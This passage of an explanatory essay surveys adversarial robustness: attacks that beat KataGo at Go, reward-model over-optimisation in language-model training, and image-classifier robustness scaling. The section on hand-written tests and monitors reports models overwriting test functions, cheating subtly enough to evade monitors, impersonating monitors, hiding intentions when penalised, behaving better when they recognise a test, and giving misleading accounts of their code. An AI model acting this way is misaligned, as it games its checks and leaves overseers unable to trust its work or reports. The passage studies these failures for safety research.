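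### How KataGo learns and chooses moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is dead if it can't avoid capture. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's neural network takes a position, estimates the chance of winning, and assigns a probability to each possible next move. A tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. It follows promising moves to a position not yet evaluated, evaluates that position with the network, and updates the estimates for the moves that led there. Each such pass is called a visit. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

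KataGo learns by self-play, in which one network plays both sides. Training makes the network's move probabilities match the results of the search, and its predictions of the winner match the outcomes of the games. Idealised versions of self-play provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in practice KataGo trains only against opponents that choose moves the same way it does.

### Training an opponent

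Wang's group kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained a second network, the adversary, on its own moves in games against KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. When its tree search reached one of KataGo's turns, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. An untrained adversary would lose every game against a strong opponent, so the researchers first trained it against early versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as it improved.

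The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used for KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the rules used for computer Go, a few stray enemy stones can stop a player's territory from counting. The researchers then changed KataGo so that it couldn't pass until passing was safe, and trained another adversary.

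This adversary found the cyclic attack. It builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few empty points next to it, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

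The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo playing without search and 95.7% of games against it at 4,096 visits. It won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search reduced the adversary's win rate only slowly. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, which the group estimated was about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A later estimate of KataGo's training compute reduces the share to 10%. Timbers and colleagues independently used a similar method to beat a copy of the Go program AlphaZero, winning 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits.

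The adversary beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, not by being a stronger Go player overall. Amateurs beat the adversary, even though KataGo beats every amateur.

Two other superhuman programs share this weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player this weak should never win. Humans can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert in the group, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

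Self-play probably didn't expose the problem because rings of this kind almost never appear in its games. In the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter estimated that rings had occurred in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of games. After KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of games from positions that already contained rings, the network's predictions for many such positions changed greatly within two months. In the 2018 dispute, Christiano had suggested training a system on the inputs it produces. Self-play does this, but KataGo's own games didn't produce the positions that an attacker would.

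### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training data in December 2022, and the original adversary gradually stopped winning. Wang's group then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Each gain in win rate took more computation than the last. The group thought it plausible that training KataGo on many more cyclic positions could make exploiting it require an impractical amount of computation.

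Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* By then KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for over a year, and the original adversary won none of its games against it. Retraining that adversary against the defended network raised its win rate to 92% and took 8% of the computing power used for the defence. The retrained adversary used only a slight variation on its old strategy.

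The win rate depends on how far KataGo searches. In the full version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues (2024) report that their best adversary against the May 2024 network won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its attack tends to use a larger, more oblong ring than the original attack. Pelrine copied this method and beat a slightly older network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. Another retrained adversary used a more intricate shape, which took him more than 20 attempts to copy at 512 visits.

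The 8% also counts all of KataGo's training as compute used for defence, although nearly all of it taught the network ordinary Go. The attacker's total includes the compute used to train the earlier adversaries from which the new one started. The last stage of retraining against the May 2024 network took only 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the 41,511 used to train that network.

### The gift attack

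To find different weaknesses, Tseng's group trained another adversary, starting from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits that network needs to be superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one stone in return. Go's superko rule forbids repeating an earlier position of the whole board, and the adversary arranges the game so that this rule prevents the capture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. Giving away the stones wouldn't help KataGo even without the rule, and the network's input marks the moves that superko forbids.

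More search works well against the gift attack because the damage is only a few moves away, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply above about 1,000 visits. In a cyclic attack, KataGo's losing move can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so a much deeper search can still miss it. The same difference affects people who copy the attacks. Pelrine made the gift attack work against KataGo at one visit, but failed at 256 and 512 visits.

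In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and from one of the new cyclic attacks to the training data. By May the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and that cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The attack using the larger, oblong ring then beat the repaired network. Training can remove a known attack quickly, but it hasn't taught KataGo to handle rings in general.

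### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng's group next trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this cycle for nine rounds. In each round of defence, 18% of the games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, which preserved most of KataGo's ordinary skill. The final defender was still superhuman, though the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

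At 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. It also beat all the earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary, trained against the final defender with 26% of the total computing power used for the defence, won 90% of its games. When the defender searched more, the adversary's win rate fell to 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All the adversaries attacked rings, differing mainly in the ring's size and position and in the shape of the group inside. A person who can defend against one version of the attack can almost certainly defend against the others, but the networks had to learn each version separately.

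The researchers also trained two new adversaries that had never played the intermediate defenders. These won 81% and 91% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The first adversary gets the defender to protect a connection between its stones when it should capture some of the many enemy stones within reach.

Nine rounds are too few to show whether the supply of cyclic attacks would run out. In adversarial training for images, the attack runs again on every batch, so the model trains on an enormous number of attacks. The Go experiment produced only nine adversaries, and nobody trained a defender against the ninth. In rounds five to eight, the researchers trained the adversaries only against defenders with at most 64 visits, because progress was slow and computing power was limited. The defenders that followed therefore had few strong attacks to learn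 from.

The compute used in each round shows no clear trend either. Each of the nine adversaries took between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days to train, and the rules for when to stop changed along the way. An adversary that has stopped improving may also start improving again. The original one made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

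### Replacing the convolutional network

All the programs known to be vulnerable used convolutional networks, though for two closed programs this was only probable. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from nearby points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

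This program took 563 GPU-days to train and won two of three games against professionals. Its training did not include the hand-made cyclic positions. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. An adversary retrained against the new program won 78% of games even when the program used 65,536 visits.

A hand-built position on an 11-by-11 board shows the error. Black is winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly too.

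Convolution therefore isn't the only cause, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They think self-play is a likely cause. Both their transformer and a small convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original adversary as their play improved, so getting stronger at Go didn't remove the problem at this scale.

Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) used this design and reduced the original adversary's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. The study did not train a new adversary against its own network, and the other defences had seemed to work until researchers trained new adversaries against them.

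### Whether the attacks became more expensive

The table compares the main attacks. It gives the computation used for each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the computation used for the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Attack | Cost (%) | Adversary's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10 | 97 at 4,096 visits; 72 at 10 million |
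| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13 | 47 at 4,096 visits; 17.5 at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6 | 91 at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13 | 65 at 4,096 visits; 27 at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 9 | 75 at 4,096 visits; 56 at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 26 | 59 at 4,096 visits; 42 at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | New adversary | 5 | 81 at 512 visits; 4 at 4,096 |
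| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467 | 78 at 65,536 visits |

An attacker who trained an exact copy of the program would use 100% of the program's training compute and win half the games, so winning with much less compute suggests a real weakness. The transformer's figure is 467% because the transformer took little compute to train and its adversary started from the original adversary, which took a lot. Retraining alone took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. The experiment shows that the weakness exists in a transformer, but not that an attacker could find it from scratch with little compute.

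Attacks on KataGo itself did become harder. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days in total, against 2,223 for the original, and it won less often. But the compute used to train KataGo had nearly doubled over the same period, so the attack still took about a tenth as much compute as KataGo's training. The nine rounds raised that fraction to 26%, though this figure includes all the earlier adversaries, some of which had made little progress. Every attack figure in the table is an upper limit, because a better method might need less compute.

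In the nine rounds alone, however, the defenders took 282 GPU-days to train and the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Blocking a known attack therefore takes far less compute than finding a new one, but the attacker can still win if a single weakness remains. Tseng's group thinks that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find attacks with less compute or get networks to generalise from fewer of them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while attackers are still learning to beat it.

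The results support part of each side's case in the 2018 dispute. Yudkowsky's view implies that a new search will find new failures after each repair. This happened in Go, with adversaries that play worse than amateurs. Failures also became harder to find by most measures, as Christiano's view implies. But no defended program met Tseng and colleagues' human standard of avoiding game-losing blunders that an ordinary player would not make. An amateur who took over at the critical moment could defend against these attacks almost every time.

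### KataGo since the attacks

KataGo's developers have since released several stronger networks. The update log lists a larger convolutional network in May 2024 and a still larger one in April 2026. Tseng's group did not attack the May 2024 network because that would have required changes to their software. The first official version of KataGo to support transformers followed in July 2026, and the project began switching its self-play to them in late August. No one appears to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against any of these networks. The 2024 transformer's failure is a reason to expect weaknesses in the new ones, but they may be harder to beat because KataGo's training run has included cyclic positions for years.

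Two reports from the summer of 2026 add little evidence on this point. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one in July. Shin started with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The deciding game was a steady contest for territory and did not resemble a cyclic attack.

In August the champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He described confusing moves that the program passively follows until it collapses, and credited the idea to people who had set very weak programs against strong ones. This sounds like the cyclic attack, which Pelrine had already used to win with the same handicap by 2023. Ke also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo, which once defeated him, if he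 had known of this weakness at the time. His account doesn't show whether the method works against KataGo's newest networks.

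## 2022 onward: what happens when a learned reward is optimised hard

The researchers who beat KataGo had to train an opponent specially to look for its weaknesses. Developers of language models run a similar search as part of ordinary training. They train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The language model can write anything, so the search isn't limited by a perturbation budget. If the search goes far enough, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

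### Reward models and optimisation pressure

To train a reward model, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The model gives each answer a number, r, and predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is chosen over B is 73%. Training adjusts the weights so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

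Developers can then optimise the score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the program changes the weights in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Researchers measure how far either method has moved from the starting model with the KL divergence. This is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the optimised model gives. If the starting model gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the new model always gives it, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling there is a standard formula:

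KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Once n is large, taking ten times as many samples adds only about 2.3 nats to the KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, developers often reduce the score by a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, to keep the language model close to where it started.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring over-optimisation with human ratings would be expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

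The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The starting model's average gold score is set to zero. The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the proxy. The group chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

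Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. These are invented values, but they show the shape of the curve:

| Samples | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Ten samples give 83% of the maximum gain. Erasing the whole gain takes about 160,000 times as many samples as reaching the peak. A proxy like this one therefore poses little danger to someone who uses best-of-n sampling with a few dozen samples.

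Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. This partly supports Christiano's guess that larger networks can be more robust, though over-optimisation still occurred with every proxy. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size.

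A larger language model was no better at exploiting the proxy, at least at the two sizes tested. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score.

At a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

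They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, and for the same later loss. A language model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL divergence without increasing the score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter its behaviour greatly at a low KL divergence.

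### Ordinary noise and extreme failures

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and only some make the answers worse. Gao's group sorted their results using a taxonomy that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of ordinary noise. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both Gaussian with mean 0 and equal variance. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected quality of 2, because on average half of the score is error. If the error has three times the variance of the quality, the expected quality is 1. In both cases the expected quality is lower than the proxy score, but it still rises as the proxy score rises, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score fell.

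Extremal Goodhart can make answers worse as optimisation continues. A proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, which is true up to a point. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the training data, where the rule no longer holds. Gao's group think this effect is mostly responsible for β. In causal Goodhart, length and quality go together only because informative answers tend to be long, so adding words doesn't improve an answer. In adversarial Goodhart, the language model deliberately manipulates the proxy. The group thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

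How bad extreme failures can get depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty can be useless if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger.

Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and that these high scores are all errors. One answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. If training raises that share to 1%, the average score goes up by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If training instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 answers, the average again goes up by at least 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so people get almost no benefit from the higher average score.

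If scores are light-tailed, with probability e^(−t) of exceeding t, both of these changes have a KL divergence of about 10, and the penalty works as intended. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets average quality grow without limit.

They tested two open reward models to see which case applies. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers written by a language model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed, which is light-tailed. They also used a gradient-based attack to search for high-scoring strings of text. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the language model would almost never have written it. Using it for 1% of answers would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of all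 possible text, so rarer strings with much higher scores may exist.

Light-tailed errors make the 2022 results harder to explain, because the gold score should not have fallen if those errors were independent of quality. Kwa's group think it probably fell because the errors depend on quality. For example, if a proxy is accurate on excellent answers but makes large errors on mediocre ones, the very highest scores will go almost entirely to mediocre answers. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too.

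### More data and fresh data

A reward model can't guide the search beyond what its data contain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out this limit for a simple model in which the qualities of different answers are independent Gaussian values with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the KL divergence, the average gain in quality is at most

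σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the second term is 8.7, so optimising beyond a KL divergence of that size can't raise this limit further. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that threshold only to 11.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score that each proxy could produce. The square root of log M fitted the results very well. For the smallest proxy it explained 99.2% of the variation, barely more than the 99.0% explained by log M itself, but for the larger proxies the difference was statistically significant. Under either formula, the gain from more data grows very slowly.

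The limit holds for every learner, so gradient descent does not cause it. The limit explains why the gold score stops rising, but not why the score then fell in the 2022 experiment. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses a proxy that scores each answer by its expected quality given the data. Optimising this proxy harder never lowers the expected quality, so the gold score levels off without falling. The fall must therefore come from the trained networks misjudging answers on which they had little data.

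Fresh labels attack that problem directly. Developers can stop after a while, ask people to compare the language model's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue. This is the retraining on new inputs that Christiano had in mind in 2018. Gao's group estimated its effect by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. After k equal rounds, the gold reward is then

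d(α − β log d + β log k)

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round to d = 12 gains only 0.07, because it goes far past the peak. Four rounds to d = 3 gain 1.68 each, or 6.7 in total. If every round is short enough, the formula has gold reward rising steadily in proportion to d.

Christiano's side would predict this, but it follows from the assumptions and the experiment didn't measure it. Gao's group expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. The formula also assumes that the gold model's labels are right. Human labels can be wrong in a consistent direction, and a language model trained on them may learn to produce answers that only look good.

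Another option is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on human choices without a reward model. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods also get worse at high KL divergence. The trained model still contains an implicit score, which can also be wrong.

### Ensembles

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust any answer on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data from different random starts. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

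Suppose the five models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, and all score another answer 3. The first answer has the higher average, 4 to 3, because of a single inflated score. The second has the higher minimum, 3 to 2. The variances are 16 and 0, so subtracting half the variance from the average gives −4 for the first answer and 3 for the second.

The experiment followed the 2022 design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. In one version, Coste and colleagues gave a quarter of the comparisons the wrong label because human raters often disagree at about that rate. With up to 12,500 samples per prompt, neither of the two cautious scores led to over-optimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

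Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious scores reduced it, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final answers noticeably worse.

An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members share. Since these five had the same architecture and data, shared mistakes are likely, much as adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers. The best-of-n test also ended at a KL divergence of about 8.4, so over-optimisation might still appear with a larger search.

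### Training reward models against attacks

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in reward models by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. Their targets included some of the best reward models of the time, with up to 340 billion parameters.

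Human judges agreed that the target had scored the worse answer higher in 79 to 100% of the cases, depending on the model. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. These answers closely resemble the fooling images of 2014. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between the models, so many of the weaknesses were specific to one network.

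Bukharin and colleagues then labelled about 1,000 of the bad answers as worse than ordinary ones, added them to the training data, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training.

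One kind of attack stopped working after two rounds, which is encouraging compared with Go, where new adversaries still won after nine. But the test doesn't rule out other kinds of attack, and it can't find answers that both reward models overrate. Adding more than about 1,000 bad answers made the results worse, probably because the answers were too similar to one another.

A stronger search gives less encouraging results. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) took answers that people had rejected and edited each one until it outscored the preferred answer or reached 512 steps, trying 256 variants at each step. They trained reward models against several attacks at once. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the average number of edits, counting a failed attack as 512.

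| Attack | Ordinary reward model | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93.3% (98 edits) | 62.7% (276 edits) |
| Word swaps chosen with the gradient | 95.3% (94 edits) | 64.7% (272 edits) |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% (49 edits) | 97.0% (83 edits) |

The attacks required more searching, but most still succeeded. With a smaller search limit, the models would have looked much safer than they are. Training against one type of attack often gave little protection against another. For example, training on small edits did not reliably stop a model from raising its score when someone inserted an irrelevant sentence.

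Even this partial robustness helped. Language models trained with the more robust reward models stayed closer to the starting model, and another language model acting as judge preferred their answers slightly more often (46% to 43% in one comparison and 46% to 40% in another, with the rest ties). Tamber and colleagues stress that no method was perfectly robust against any of the attacks.

### Whether the reward model has to be robust

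FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that many plans for aligning AI will fail because the main system will exploit the helper models that train or check it. The essay rates each plan by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit those models.

In 2023 FAR.AI rated training on a learned reward as high risk, because the main system learns to raise the score it gets from a helper model. Imitating human examples is safer because the main system only has to match them, but this limits it to roughly human performance. Tools that only inspect a finished system are also safer, as long as developers don't keep changing the system until it passes. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms the world, and a 35% chance that they never would. It therefore favoured alignment methods that still work when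 helper models are flawed.

Critics replied that developers release the language model and can throw the reward model away. The reward model only has to score the language model's current answers correctly. When it scores bad answers too highly, those answers appear among the ones people compare, and the resulting labels correct it. On this view, poor robustness means that training needs more human labels, and larger models have so far needed fewer. The critics also thought that exploiting the reward model would mostly produce useless answers, which developers would notice and have a commercial reason to fix.

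The iterated formula from 2022 and the commercial success of models trained this way both support this reply. The disagreement is mainly about how many labels are needed. If each correction also fixes many similar mistakes, the number may be manageable. If people have to correct almost every mistake separately, as happened with the variants of the cyclic attack in Go, it could be far too large. The need for labels may also grow when developers want a system to do things that no person can do, because it has to learn much more from the reward.

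The language model may also keep what it learned while the reward model was wrong. Later training might remove the bad behaviour or teach the model to hide it better. Developers could avoid this by going back to an earlier version of the language model each time they correct the reward model, so that the version they keep was never rewarded for exploiting the mistake. This would take more labels and computation.

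The reply also doesn't apply to every use of a reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model's scores determine which answer users see, so its mistakes directly affect the output. An evaluator's mistakes also directly affect which plan is chosen when a planner searches for the one the evaluator rates highest, which was the case that worried Yudkowsky.

### Learned graders and hand-written tests

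Many recent reports of models gaming their training do not involve a learned reward. For example, a developer may reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. If the model can overwrite the function that runs the tests, it can pass them all without solving the problem. NIST describes reward hacking as models settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, and says developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it.

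When a model exploits an error in a hand-written test, we see what strong optimisation does to a flawed target. But the error is a programmer's mistake, so it isn't evidence of whether gradient descent leaves squiggles in the functions it learns. For that, we need cases in which a model fools another trained network.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a post on Anthropic's research blog, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) cite the safety documents for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as evidence that recent models still hack their rewards. Developers often respond by adding a monitor, such as a second language model that reads each attempt and reports cheating, and penalising what it reports. But a monitor used this way can be over-optimised just as a reward model can, because training against it can teach the model to cheat in ways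 it misses. Models have learned to cheat too subtly for the monitor to notice and to trick the monitor by impersonating it.

One remedy leaves the reward unchanged. When a monitor detects cheating, training changes only a separate set of weights, which the developers delete when training ends. In experiments, this also prevented cheating that the monitor could not detect, perhaps because the deleted weights had learned similar behaviour as well. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

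Monitors may work better if developers don't train against them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to read the written reasoning of stronger OpenAI models on coding tasks. This could detect reward hacking far better than looking only at the models' actions and final answers. But penalising a model for what the monitor finds can lead it to hide its intentions.

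Models have also begun to reason about how people grade them, which brings them closer to the adversarial Goodhart that Gao's group did not expect to see in 2022. In one of the hypothetical examples OpenAI has published, the instructions forbade the model to use code. The model considered whether anyone would penalise it for using code, noted that people could see what it ran, and decided to follow the instructions.

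This makes lower rates of cheating harder to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A November forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), suggests that part of the drop may come from models recognising tests. On a benchmark designed to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

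Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed test in an ordinary programming benchmark by doing much of the work outside the part of the program that the test measured. When the automatic grader marked some of Fable's solutions as cheating, peralice at first believed the model's explanations and assumed that the grader was faulty, but then found that the numbers in the explanations did not match the ones in the code. peralice calls the findings tentative because they come from a few days' work.

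## 2023 onward: scale, adversarial training and human perception

People often disagree about which answer is better, so it is hard to measure how far a reward model has gone wrong. Image classifiers are easier to check, because anyone can look at an image that fooled one and say what it shows. Since 2023, researchers have used human judgements of images to study whether larger networks trained on more adversarial images make the same mistakes as people. If they don't, a search can still find images that fool the network but not people.

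### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why nobody had solved the CIFAR-10 problem after a decade of work. To test whether researchers had used too little computation, they trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on different amounts of data.

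CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the researchers used image generators to make up to 100 million more. They made seven sets of differing quality, measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that would be zero for a perfect generator. During training, they attacked every image with ten PGD steps within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Each training step therefore took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

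The group then fitted a formula to the results. For a perfect image generator it is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but nothing shrinks the 0.48. Worse images raise this constant, to about 0.56 for the best generators the group had. The loss combines performance on ordinary and attacked images, and a straight line converts it to accuracy under a PGD attack:

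accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × loss

The group's best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeats. For a network like this, the three terms come to about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 73.5%. It scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and 93.68% on unaltered images. According to the law, earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. With the same computation as the previous record holder, a network less than a third of its size scored about one percentage point higher.

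As N and D grow without limit, the formula reduces to its constant term and predicts that accuracy will level off at about 90% with perfect generated images, or 84% with the existing generators. Getting close to 90% would require about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 700 million times the computation used for their best network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. According to the formula, it would also require a few trillion parameters and tens of trillions of images.

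The exact ceiling deserves little trust. A formula with a constant term will nearly always predict a ceiling, and a second formula that the group fitted to the same kind of data has a constant of 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. The straight line used to convert loss to accuracy can't hold at every loss, since it gives 126% accuracy at zero loss. The forecast also extends about nine orders of magnitude beyond any network the group trained. The slow rate of improvement near present-day scales is better supported, because the formula correctly predicted results for two sets of images that the group hadn't used to fit it.

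Even 10³⁰ operations is far from a physical limit, so the forecast implies only that existing methods are impractical. That is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, which is about all the computing power in the universe.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% suggests that some attacked images are impossible to classify correctly. To check this, Bartoldson's group examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the group labelled all of these, first in their attacked form and then in their original form, and rated their confidence each time. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

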